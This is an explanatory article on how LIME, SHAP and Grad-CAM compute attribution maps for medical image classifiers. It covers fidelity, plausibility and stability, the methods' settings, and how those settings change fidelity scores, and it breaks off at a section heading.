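# Comparing LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on medical images: what differences in fidelity scores show

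## The three methods and the question of fidelity

LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are methods that show which parts of an image influenced how a computer program classified it. Researchers in medical imaging apply them to X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and clinical photographs, usually to check whether a program trained to recognise a disease responds to diseased tissue or to something else in the picture. The three methods can give different results for the same image. Many papers therefore rank them by a score for fidelity, also called faithfulness, which is how well a method's result describes what the program relied on.

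### An X-ray, a probability and a map

To a computer, a chest X-ray is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. An image classifier is a program that turns this grid into a probability for each possible diagnosis, such as 0.90 for pneumonia. Most classifiers in medical imaging are convolutional neural networks, which process the image in layers. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later layers respond to larger patterns, and the last layer converts the result into probabilities. The network learns these patterns in training by adjusting millions of internal values until its outputs fit the labels on a large set of images, so reading the program's code does not reveal why the X-ray scored 0.90 for pneumonia.

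An attribution map scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it contributed to the classifier's prediction. Software usually lays the map over the X-ray in colour, with red for the highest scores. If the red area covers a cloudy patch in the lower right lung, where a radiologist would also look, the prediction seems well founded.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced in 2016, divides the X-ray into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels. It makes many copies of the image with different patches hidden, then fits a surrogate model, a simple and usually linear formula that approximates the classifier's output on those copies. Each patch's weight in the formula is its score on the map.

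SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) followed in 2017. It uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are patches or pixels and the payoff is the prediction. The share given to each patch or pixel depends on how much the prediction changes, on average, when it is added to different combinations of the others.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, which are small grids recording where in the image the network detected each pattern. It weights each grid by its influence on the pneumonia score, adds the weighted grids together, and stretches the result to the size of the X-ray to produce the attribution map.

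Methods that define importance in such different ways can be expected to disagree somewhat. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) treat small differences as normal and large ones as a warning, for example when one method highlights a mass in the lung and another highlights the edge of the image. They advise against simply keeping the map that fits clinical intuition. A radiologist who does this is no longer using the map to check the classifier.

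### Fidelity, plausibility, stability and usefulness

Papers often call an attribution map "good" without saying in what respect. The word can refer to at least four properties, and a map can have any of them without the others.

Fidelity describes how well an explanation map reflects the classifier's behavior. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) sets a strict standard, under which a map should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. A common check is the deletion test, which removes regions from most to least important according to the map and records how fast the prediction score falls.

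Plausibility is how well a map matches what a clinician considers relevant, regardless of what the classifier relied on. A radiologist can judge it by eye, or researchers can measure the overlap between the map and a radiologist's outline of the lesion. Neither procedure involves the classifier's computation.

Stability is how little a map changes when someone reruns the method or slightly alters the image. Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, split stability into reliability, meaning consistent results for similar inputs, and robustness, meaning results that survive noise or deliberate tampering. A stable map can still be wrong. For example, an edge filter produces the same outline of the ribs on every run but ignores the classifier entirely.

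A map is useful if it helps a clinician do something better than they would without it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of evidence. Expert review can establish that a map looks anatomically sensible, but only a reader study, in which clinicians assess cases under controlled conditions, can show whether the map changes their performance. That change may be for the worse if a convincing map encourages them to accept a wrong prediction. Presentation also affects usefulness. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) lists colour palettes, mental effort and fit with the radiology workflow among the factors that determine usability.

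The pneumonia classifier shows how much these properties can differ. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. According to *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026), the networks could recognise metal tokens specific to each hospital and used them as a stand-in for how common pneumonia was there. Such a token is a useful clue only when the test images come from the same hospitals.

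Suppose a classifier relies heavily on the token, and two methods each produce a map for that classifier. The first map puts its highest scores on the token, in a corner of the film, and leaves the lungs almost blank. This map is faithful, though a radiologist would call it nonsense. It may also be very stable, and it is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but not to a clinician looking for the infection. The second map highlights the inflamed lung, so it looks right but misrepresents the classifier. Durak and colleagues consider this kind of map more worrying because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking. The second method will score higher if a study measures overlap with a radiologist's outline, while a deletion test should favour the first.

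Such classifiers are not rare. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their COVID-19 classifiers lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems, a sign that the networks relied on peculiarities of the original sources. Durak and colleagues also cite classifiers for collapsed lungs that responded to the chest drains used to treat the condition.

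Measurements on real scans show the same separation, but less dramatically. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a brain tumour classifier on MRI slices from 233 patients, one with ordinary training and one with an extra objective that encouraged its Grad-CAM maps to move with the image when the image was flipped or cropped. The second version's maps agreed better with radiologists' tumour outlines. The highest-scoring pixel fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the first version, and the share of the map's total score inside the tumour was 18.0%, compared with 11.2%.

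The experiment gives no good evidence that fidelity changed in either direction. The ordinary version scored better on a deletion test (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better). The other version scored better on an insertion test, which reveals regions from most to least important and records how fast the prediction rises (0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better). Both scored 0.57 on a third test. The deletion and insertion gaps are no larger than the typical variation between the five splits of the data. The experiment also compares maps of two different classifiers, and a deletion score depends on the classifier as well as on the map.

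Poolpol and colleagues avoided that complication by running seven methods, including Grad-CAM but not LIME or SHAP, on a single breast MRI classifier. In malignant cases, most of the methods that explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, so their maps looked similar. Their average deletion scores, where lower is better, still differed. Grad-CAM scored 0.34 and HiResCAM, a closely related method, scored 0.42, compared with 0.51 for a random map. Conversely, Grad-CAM tied with a method based on the network's attention weights, although their maps looked different for scans without a lesion.

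### How often researchers use the methods, and how seldom they test the maps

Grad-CAM dominates when the input is an image. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* (2025), which describes a classifier for children's chest X-rays, calls it the de facto standard for medical images. Recent reviews support this. The table compares counts from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Cancer Classification in Medical Imaging* (Ghauth and Kustiawan, 2026), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026), *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (2026), and the dental and general healthcare reviews already mentioned. A study that used several methods counts once for each.

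| Review | Studies covered | Grad-CAM | SHAP | LIME | Studies that tested maps quantitatively |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghauth and Kustiawan | 46 on cancer images | 34 | 10 | 15 | 5, plus 8 that also judged by eye |
| Al-Hammad and colleagues | 61 on dental images | 36 | 6 | 2 | 6 for overlap with marked regions, none for fidelity |
| Bhati and colleagues | 32 on 3D scans | 21, with variants | 2 | no separate count | 4 |
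| *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* | 127 on photographs | 31 | 3 | 1 | no count |
| Aravindkumar and colleagues | 36 in healthcare, 10 of them on imaging | about 12 | about 21 | about 11 | no count |

SHAP leads only in the last row, where most of the studies explain predictions from tables of patient data or sensor readings. The same caution applies to the largest count available, from Fotopoulos (2026), *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, which covered 371 studies. It found SHAP ahead of Grad-CAM for CT (50 studies against 29, out of 139) but far behind it for mammography (3 against 19, out of 46). Many of the studies in this review gave their importance scores to clinical variables or to radiomic features, which are numbers computed from a tumour's shape and texture, so the SHAP counts can't be read as counts of SHAP attribution maps. LIME appears in only a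 handful of the 371 studies, but in about a third of those reviewed by Ghauth and Kustiawan, who included the skin and microscope images that Fotopoulos left out.

Researchers use explanation methods much more often than they test them. Durak and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology, published between 2016 and the start of 2021. Of these, 179 used an explanation method, but only one formally measured the quality of its explanations. Newer figures are slightly better. In Fotopoulos's review, 193 of the 371 studies reported some validation of their explanations. The largest group of these, 104 studies, relied on experts or users, who typically judged whether the explanation looked reasonable. Ten relied on quantitative metrics, but most of those metrics measured the accuracy of the classifier's predictions rather than the quality of the explanations.

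Ghauth and Kustiawan report a higher rate of testing, partly because they excluded studies that made no attempt to evaluate their explanations. Even so, 27 of their 46 studies judged the maps by visual inspection. The imbalance is greatest in the 61 dental studies, of which 56 checked in some way whether the map fell in an anatomically sensible place and none tested fidelity. One measured clinicians' trust and three measured usability. Of the four 3D studies that measured anything, two removed parts of the scan to see whether the prediction changed.

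Direct comparisons of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are even rarer. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that 40 of 213 brain tumour MRI studies used an explanation method, and it names one that combined all three. Studies that use all three do not always compare them. Aravindkumar and colleagues describe a study that applied them to a kidney CT classifier, with a dataset of 12,446 images, but reported no measurement of fidelity or stability for any of them.

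### When one method scores higher

Few papers report fidelity scores, so those that do can be influential, and the differences between methods can look decisive. One attempt to pool published scores produced averages of 0.81, 0.54 and 0.38 for the three methods. The most modest conclusion a reader may draw from such numbers is that one method's maps scored higher on a particular test, with a particular classifier, set of images and settings. A bolder conclusion is that the method will also describe other classifiers better. A reader may go further and conclude that its maps are a safer guide to disease, or that a hospital should prefer software that displays them.

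A map can be faithful to the classifier without showing disease. In the token example, the most faithful map of the bad classifier points away from the lungs. A ranking of methods on one fidelity test may not hold on another either. When Poolpol and colleagues changed what they put in place of the removed regions, the ranking changed, although the classifier and the maps stayed the same. When a study reports that one method is more faithful than another, how much of the difference comes from the methods, how much comes from the way the researchers ran and scored them, and which of the bolder conclusions still hold?

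## How LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM compute their maps, and which settings change them

Two fidelity scores can differ partly because of how the maps were computed, since LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are each a family of procedures. Two researchers who apply LIME to the same X-ray and classifier can get different maps if they divide the image into different patches and hide them behind different colours. SHAP covers several algorithms, some of which score single pixels and others whole patches. Grad-CAM has fewer settings, but its map depends heavily on which layer of the network the researcher chooses.

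### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work with any classifier. It needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. For an image, the procedure has five steps:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels.
2. The software draws random masks. A mask is a list with one entry per superpixel: 1 to keep it, 0 to hide it.
3. For each mask, the software makes a copy of the image in which a fill covers the hidden superpixels, and runs the classifier on the copy.
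4. Each copy receives a weight, which is higher if the copy is closer to the original image.
5. The software fits the surrogate model, a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from the mask. Its coefficients are the scores on the map.

The fit minimises this quantity, summed over all the masks:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is a mask, f(z) is the classifier's probability for the copy made with that mask, and g(z) is the linear formula's estimate of that probability. π(z) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) penalizes complicated formulas. A coefficient of 0.3 means keeping that superpixel raises the estimated probability by 0.3, whichever other superpixels are visible.

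LIME's standard software differs from the 2016 paper, so a study that cites the paper and runs the software unchanged uses a different procedure from the one it cites. In the paper, hidden superpixels turn grey, each copy's weight depends on the distance between its pixel values and the original's, and the formula keeps only a fixed number of superpixels (ten in the image example). *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the software's defaults. An algorithm called quickshift forms the superpixels by grouping pixels that are close in position and colour. The software makes 1,000 copies of the image, in which each superpixel has a one-half probability of being hidden, and fills the hidden ones with their average colour. The weights depend on the distance between masks, and the fit is a ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients slightly instead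 of dropping most of them.

Segmentation limits what a LIME map can show, since every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score. In *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023), LIME divided brain MRI slices into an average of 40 superpixels each, which were generally larger than the relevant anatomical structures and did not follow their outlines.

A misplaced superpixel boundary also changes the scores. Garreau and Mardaoui considered a toy classifier that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a given shape are bright, and 0 otherwise. With a black fill, a superpixel that contains the whole shape scores 1. If the shape is spread over p superpixels, each scores about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, which is 0.5 for two superpixels and 0.125 for four. The score halves even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second superpixel. A lesion that the segmentation splits can therefore rank below an equally important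 lesion that it leaves whole.

LIME's map depends on how the image is divided into segments, and researchers have tried several remedies. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which reports that noise in an image can greatly change the size of the superpixels, lets the user outline a skin lesion by hand before an algorithm divides up the rest. The map follows the lesion neatly, but partly because of the user's outline, which carries no information about the classifier. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) used two other variants. One averages the maps from three segmentation algorithms. The other ignores the content of the image and adds up the maps from seven square grids of 9 to 576 squares each. Both are legitimate forms of LIME, but they produce visibly different maps of the same tissue.

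The fill matters because LIME measures the effect of replacing a patch with something else. Garreau and Mardaoui calculated the coefficients for a classifier that is simply a weighted sum of pixel values. The score of a superpixel is then

Σ (weight of pixel) × (value of pixel − value of fill)

summed over the pixels in it. This has an awkward consequence for X-rays. Suppose a classifier recognises a cloudy lung by adding up brightness, with the same weight for every pixel in a patch. The default fill replaces the pixels with their own average, which leaves the total brightness of the patch unchanged. LIME gives the patch a score of zero, although its brightness drove the prediction. A black fill would give it a high score. Real classifiers are more complicated, but the same problem can arise wherever the fill resembles what it replaces. Blake and colleagues suspected as much for MRI, where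 the tissue is so uniform that mean-filled copies differ little from one another.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) introduced LIME-G, which uses a generative network to fill the hidden superpixels with more realistic content and leaves every other step of LIME unchanged. The choice of fill affects the map and, as a separate problem, the scores in a deletion test.

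The weights in step 4 are meant to make the linear formula local, so that it describes the classifier's behaviour near the original image. In the software, the weight of a copy depends only on the share of superpixels it keeps:

π = exp(−(1 − √share kept)² / 2ν²), with ν = 0.25

LIME gives the untouched image a weight of 1 and a copy that keeps half its superpixels a weight of 0.50. Randomly masked copies are rarely close to the original. With 50 superpixels, more than 95% of copies keep between 18 and 32, and their weights range only from 0.28 to 0.73. Default LIME therefore describes how the classifier behaves when roughly half of the image is missing.

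### The Shapley value and the meaning of "absent"

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) define SHAP's shares by a rule called the Shapley value. Let M be the number of players, which may be patches or pixels. Let S be a set of players that does not include player i, and let v(S) be the prediction when only the players in S are present. The share of player i is

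φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every possible set S, and |S| is the number of players in it. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when player i joins the set. The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in S come before player i when all the players line up in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that a player makes on joining, over all possible orders.

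Suppose a scan shows three equivalent lesions. Any one of them raises the prediction by 0.8, and a second or third adds nothing. The three lesions can be added in six orders. A given lesion comes first in two of these, where it adds 0.8, and it adds nothing in the other four. Its Shapley value is the average over all six orders, 2/6 × 0.8, or about 0.267, and the three lesions' values add up to 0.8.

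Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties at once. The contributions add up exactly to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the classifier changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof takes v(S) as given, but someone still has to choose what replaces the absent features, because a classifier can't process an X-ray with parts missing. Some papers nevertheless cite the proof as a reason to expect higher fidelity from SHAP.

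Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, distinguish three common answers:

- A baseline puts a fixed value in every absent pixel, such as black or the image mean.
- The marginal approach takes the absent pixels from other images, whatever the visible part of this image looks like, and averages the predictions.
- The conditional approach averages over content that would fit the visible part, such as lung tissue that continues the visible ribs.

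The original definition of SHAP is conditional. Lundberg and Lee simplify it first to the marginal approach, by assuming that features are independent, and then to a baseline, by assuming that the model is linear. Neighbouring pixels in a scan are far from independent, so these assumptions are strong in medical imaging.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues for the conditional approach because it alone is consistent with the laws of probability and the actual distribution of the data. It is also the hardest approach to estimate, and it can give credit to pixels the classifier did not use. For example, the pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital's metal token, but the border of the film might also reveal the hospital. If the border is visible and the token is hidden, a conditional fill will tend to restore the token, so the border receives part of the credit.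 This is an error if the question is which pixels the classifier used, but not if the question is which pixels carry information about its prediction.

### Kernel SHAP and LIME on the same three lesions

Calculating Shapley values exactly for an image with 50 patches would require about a quadrillion predictions. Kernel SHAP estimates them with the same steps as LIME: it hides random sets of patches, runs the classifier and fits a weighted linear formula. Lundberg and Lee showed that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit has no penalty for complexity and a mask that keeps k of the M patches has the weight

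(M − 1) / ( C(M, k) × k × (M − k) )

where C(M, k) is the number of different masks that keep k patches. For the full image and the fully hidden image the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to match the classifier exactly in those two cases.

When Kernel SHAP and LIME use the same patches and fill, they differ mainly in how they weight the masks. Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to masks that keep almost all or almost none of the patches. With 50 patches, the masks that keep only one have almost 13 times as much total weight as the masks that keep 25. LIME's software hides each patch with a probability of one half, so it would almost never draw a mask that keeps only one patch.

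In the three-lesion example, if all masks have equal weight, a lesion's coefficient is the average prediction when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden. There are eight possible masks. The prediction rises by 0.8 in all four masks that keep a given lesion. Three of the four masks that hide it leave another lesion visible, so the average rise across those four is 0.6. The lesion's coefficient is therefore 0.2, compared with a Shapley value of 0.267.

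Covert and colleagues identified two further weightings that turn the same linear fit into other familiar methods. Together, the four give very different results for the lesions:

| Weighting of the masks | Resulting method | Score of each lesion | Sum of the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only masks that keep at most one patch | Adding one patch to an empty image | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Shapley weights | Kernel SHAP | 0.267 | 0.8 |
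| Equal weights | Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Only masks that hide at most one patch | Leave-one-out, also called occlusion | 0 | 0 |

LIME's own weights fall between the last two rows. Lin and colleagues describe how LIME approaches the Banzhaf value as the kernel widens, and leave-one-out as it narrows. The effect of a given kernel width also depends on the number of superpixels. With the default width and an image of 50 superpixels, three of which contain the lesions, each lesion scores about 0.19, close to the result for equal weights. If the image had three superpixels, the same width would give each lesion a score of almost zero, because the mask that hides all three lesions has a weight of 0.0003.

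These differences can alter a ranking. Suppose the prediction rises by 0.6 if at least one of three lesions is present, and by a further 0.17 if a metal token is present, regardless of the lesions. Kernel SHAP gives each lesion 0.20 and ranks all three above the token, while an equal-weight fit gives each lesion 0.15 and ranks the token first. Both results are correct because the methods measure slightly different things, but a deletion test would remove the regions in a different order for each map and could give the two maps different scores.

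A comparison of LIME and SHAP can isolate the effect of their different weightings only if both methods use the same patches and the same fill. In their test on images of handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee modified LIME to score single pixels and ran both LIME and SHAP with 50,000 samples. Medical comparisons often run each software package with its own defaults, so a difference between the LIME and SHAP results may come from the segmentation or the fill as much as from the weighting.

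### Deep, Gradient and Partition SHAP

Deep SHAP uses the network's internal structure to score every pixel. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares the network's internal values for an image with those for a reference image and traces the difference in output back to the pixels, layer by layer. Lundberg and Lee derived Shapley values for small components of the network, such as a step that picks the largest of several numbers, and chained them together. This is fast but only approximates the Shapley values of the whole network.

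Deep SHAP uses a background set of images to represent absent pixels. For a linear model, a pixel's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average value in the background set, so a pixel that matches the average scores zero. The choice of background images determines what the map explains. Da Silva used 200 randomly chosen tissue patches without a tumour in the centre, so the maps explain why a patch scored higher than tumour-free tissue. If the background set included tumours, the maps would explain why a patch scored differently from an average patch, and could assign lower scores to features that most tumours share.

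Gradient SHAP also scores pixels using a background set. It blends the image with background images in random proportions and calculates the gradient for each blend, which measures how much the output changes when one input value changes slightly. It then multiplies each gradient by the difference between the image and the background image, and averages the results. Gradient SHAP extends integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a straight path from a single reference image to the input image.

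Pixel scores and patch scores are not directly comparable, but adding up the pixel scores within each patch, or superpixel, makes them more comparable. Garreau and Mardaoui added up integrated gradients scores this way on 1,000 photographs and compared the five highest-scoring superpixels with LIME's top five. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either list. The overlap was between 0.35 and 0.43 for three large networks of the kind hospitals would use, against about 0.05 for a random choice. It was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small images.

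Partition SHAP divides the image into large blocks, divides those into smaller ones, and splits the prediction among them level by level. The results are Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. The grouping can affect the scores. Suppose the first cut puts two of the three equivalent lesions in the left half of the image and one in the right half. Each half gets 0.4, so the two lesions on the left score 0.2 each, while the one on the right scores 0.4.

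Blake and colleagues used SHAP with Owen values on brain scans, blurring parts of each image to represent their absence. Different blur window sizes gave different maps, and some maps were empty because no blurred copy changed the classifier's decision. They found no single best size and settled on 64 × 64 pixels for 256 × 256 images.

| Variant | What gets a score | What replaces an absent part | What it needs from the network | Varies between runs with the same settings? |
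|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Usually superpixels | A fill or a background set | Outputs only | Yes, unless it tries every mask |
| Deep SHAP | Pixels | A background set | Internal values | No, if the background set is fixed |
| Gradient SHAP | Pixels | Blends with a background set | Gradients | Yes |
| Partition SHAP | Nested blocks | Often a blur | Outputs only | No, if the blocks and fill are fixed |

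### Variation between runs

LIME and Kernel SHAP use random masks, so two runs on the same image can produce different maps. In *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images*, Balve and Hendrix (2024) ran LIME five times on the same mammogram and got substantially different maps. Kernel SHAP, which they applied to 100 superpixels, varied less. Grad-CAM involves no random step and gave the same map every time.

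The variation depends mostly on the number of masks. In an ordinary linear fit to masks that hide half the patches, the random error of a coefficient is about 2s/√n, where n is the number of masks and s is the typical gap between the linear formula and the classifier's output. If s is 0.1, 1,000 masks give an error of about 0.006, so patches whose scores differ by less than about 0.01 can easily swap ranks between runs. Using 10,000 masks, as da Silva did, reduces the error by a factor of about three.

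Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients stabilize as the number of masks grows, but their proof requires a number of masks that rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. This worst-case guarantee is much too pessimistic for practical use, but it suggests that a finer segmentation needs more masks. An image with ten patches has only 1,024 possible masks, so Kernel SHAP can try them all and remove the randomness of sampling.

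Blake and colleagues note that LIME can produce different maps for the same image even with the same random seed, a setting that makes software repeat the same sequence of random numbers. Earlier work on tissue images had reported this too. Even if a fixed seed made the maps repeatable, it would hide the variation without reducing it. *"Why Should You Trust My Explanation?"* (2019) treats the variation as uncertainty that users of LIME should take into account. The variation can also bias a comparison, because noise in the order of the patches tends to lower a map's fidelity score. LIME may therefore score lower than Grad-CAM only because it used too few masks.

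### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM looks inside the network. As Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) explain in *Grad-CAM*, the software first runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last. It then calculates the gradient of the score for the chosen diagnosis with respect to every cell of every feature map. The average gradient over a feature map is the weight of that map:

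αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for the diagnosis, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The software adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

map = ReLU( Σ αₖ × Aₖ )

Finally, it enlarges the result to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between cells with smooth transitions.

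In Grad-CAM, the score y is the network's raw score for the diagnosis, before softmax converts the scores for all diagnoses into probabilities. LIME usually explains the probability. A region can raise the probability of pneumonia by lowering the raw score for "healthy". LIME would give that region a positive weight, but a Grad-CAM map for pneumonia would not show it.

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend computing Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer, as the best compromise between responding to complex patterns and preserving their positions in the image. Maps from earlier layers have finer detail, but in the researchers' tests on ResNet, a type of neural network, they distinguished less well between different objects.

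Grad-CAM's map is coarse when it is computed from the last convolutional layer. Many networks halve the width and height of the image five times, which shrinks it 32-fold in each direction. An X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels ends up as a grid of 7 × 7 cells, about as many regions as LIME typically has superpixels. The tissue patches that da Silva uses are 96 × 96 pixels, which leaves only 3 × 3 cells. Their labels record whether there is a tumour in the central 32 × 32 pixels, which correspond to the central cell. Interpolation turns the nine numbers into a smooth patch of colour that looks far more detailed than the information behind it. Blake and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a network reduced a head scan of 120 × 120 × 120 points to 3 × 3 × 3 cells. Each cell covered 64,000 points, too many for the map to be clinically useful.

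LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM treat evidence against a diagnosis differently, and differences between their maps partly reflect this. Grad-CAM's ReLU step removes such evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because negative regions in a photograph are likely to belong to other objects, and because the maps located objects less well without it. In a medical image, evidence against a disease can be just as important to the classifier. If a clear lung border lowers the score for pneumonia, Grad-CAM leaves it blank, as it would a region that had no effect. Kernel SHAP and LIME both give the border a negative score, but LIME's software by default displays only the patches with the highest positive scores. Da Silva took the absolute values of the Deep SHAP maps, so evidence for and against a tumour looked the same.

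### Places the network did not use

Averaging the gradients can also put highlights in the wrong place, as Draelos and Carin (2020) pointed out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. For example, a feature map might have two cells, one over the lung and one over the heart, both with a value of 2. The gradient is 3 for the lung and −1 for the heart. If the network's score is the sum of each value times its gradient, the lung contributes 6 and the heart contributes −2. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to get 1 and gives both cells a score of 2, so the heart looks like evidence for the diagnosis even though it counted against it.

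Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps, so it would return 6 and −2. Some convolutional networks end in a single fully connected layer, which computes the scores as weighted sums of all the cells. For these networks, Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer shows exactly what each cell contributed to the score, which Grad-CAM does not guarantee.

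The difference between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps depends on the network. Many common designs, including the standard ResNet and DenseNet families, average each feature map before the final layer. Every cell of a feature map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing and the two methods produce identical maps. In networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as the one Balve and Hendrix used for mammograms, the maps can differ and neither method has the guarantee.

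To measure the difference, Draelos and Carin removed the averaging of feature maps from a ResNet and a DenseNet, then tested both on photographs of everyday objects. HiResCAM's distance from the cells' true contributions was zero, as the proof requires, while Grad-CAM's was above zero for all 20 types of object. Grad-CAM's maps were less faithful but more plausible. They overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines (average IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet), and online workers who compared 250 pairs of maps usually found them larger, smoother and more focused on the object.

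Their medical evidence consists of examples. On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM appeared to show that the network had used the heart and the body wall to detect two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) compares the methods on such scans in more detail. It had to extend Grad-CAM to three dimensions by averaging the gradients over depth as well as height and width, so a larger volume means averaging over more locations.

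For both methods, the guarantee applies only to the cells of the last layer, and each cell draws on an area of the image much larger than the square it covers on the enlarged map. A cell over the lung can therefore respond partly to something beside the lung. The guarantee also does not ensure a good result on a fidelity test. HiResCAM, for example, had a worse deletion score in the study by Poolpol and colleagues.

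### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM needs feature maps, and vision transformers do not have them in the usual form. A transformer divides the image into square patches and represents each one by a token, a list of numbers. In each block, a mechanism called attention passes information between all the tokens. Many transformers also have a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and from which the network calculates the diagnosis.

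To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, a researcher sets the class token aside, arranges the other tokens in a grid, and treats each position in their lists of numbers as a feature map. The choice of layer matters here too. If the network calculates the diagnosis from the class token alone, the other tokens cannot affect it after the last block, so their gradients are zero and a map taken there is blank. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to a transformer for retinal photographs, and took both maps from the first normalisation layer of the last block. That layer comes before the block's attention step, so the other tokens can still affect the class token.

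Attention makes these maps harder to interpret because, by the last block, a token may hold information from anywhere in the image. A high score at a token's position is therefore weaker evidence that the classifier used that region. The proof for HiResCAM covers only certain convolutional networks. LIME and Kernel SHAP use only inputs and outputs, so they work on transformers unchanged, although superpixels may cut across the transformer's patches. Lin and colleagues mention a SHAP method for transformers that avoids this by using those patches as its units.

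### What a paper has to report

The choice of classifier also changes the maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained several networks to predict how authentic computer-generated images would seem to people, and made maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a masking method. Some networks gave consistent maps when retrained from a different random start, but maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted equally well. The images were not medical, but the result is a reason to compare explanation methods on the same trained network and to name that network.

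With the settings in the table below, another researcher could reproduce the procedure behind each name.

| Method | Setting to report | Examples | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Network, diagnosis and type of output explained | Probability or raw score | Whether evidence against other diagnoses counts |
| All three | Treatment of negative scores | Signed, absolute or positive only | Whether evidence against the diagnosis is visible |
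| LIME | Segmentation algorithm and number of superpixels | Quickshift, SLIC or square grids | Detail, and the scores of lesions that a boundary splits |
| LIME | Fill | Mean colour, grey, black or generated tissue | Which patches appear to matter |
| LIME | Number of masks, random seeds and number of runs | 1,000 or 10,000 masks | Random error in the scores |
| LIME | Distance measure, kernel width and type of fit | Cosine distance, width 0.25, ridge regression | Credit for regions that can replace one another |
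| SHAP | Variant | Kernel, Deep, Gradient or Partition | Almost everything below |
| SHAP | Unit | Pixels, superpixels or nested blocks | Detail, and how credit is divided |
| SHAP | Fill or background set, with the number and source of its images | 200 tumour-free patches, or a 64 × 64 blur | What the prediction is compared with |
| SHAP | Number of masks or background samples, seeds and number of runs | All 1,024 masks for ten patches | Random error in the scores |
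| Grad-CAM | Layer, and size of the grid before enlargement | Last convolutional layer, 7 × 7 cells | Detail and position |
| Grad-CAM | Final layers of the network | Averaged feature maps, or several fully connected layers | Whether averaging the gradients can highlight unused places |
| Grad-CAM | Scaling and method of enlargement | Scaled from 0 to 1, bilinear | Apparent strength and smoothness |
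| Grad-CAM on a transformer | Block, layer and arrangement of the tokens | First normalisation layer of the last block | Whether the map is meaningful or blank |

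## Choosing what to measure as fidelity

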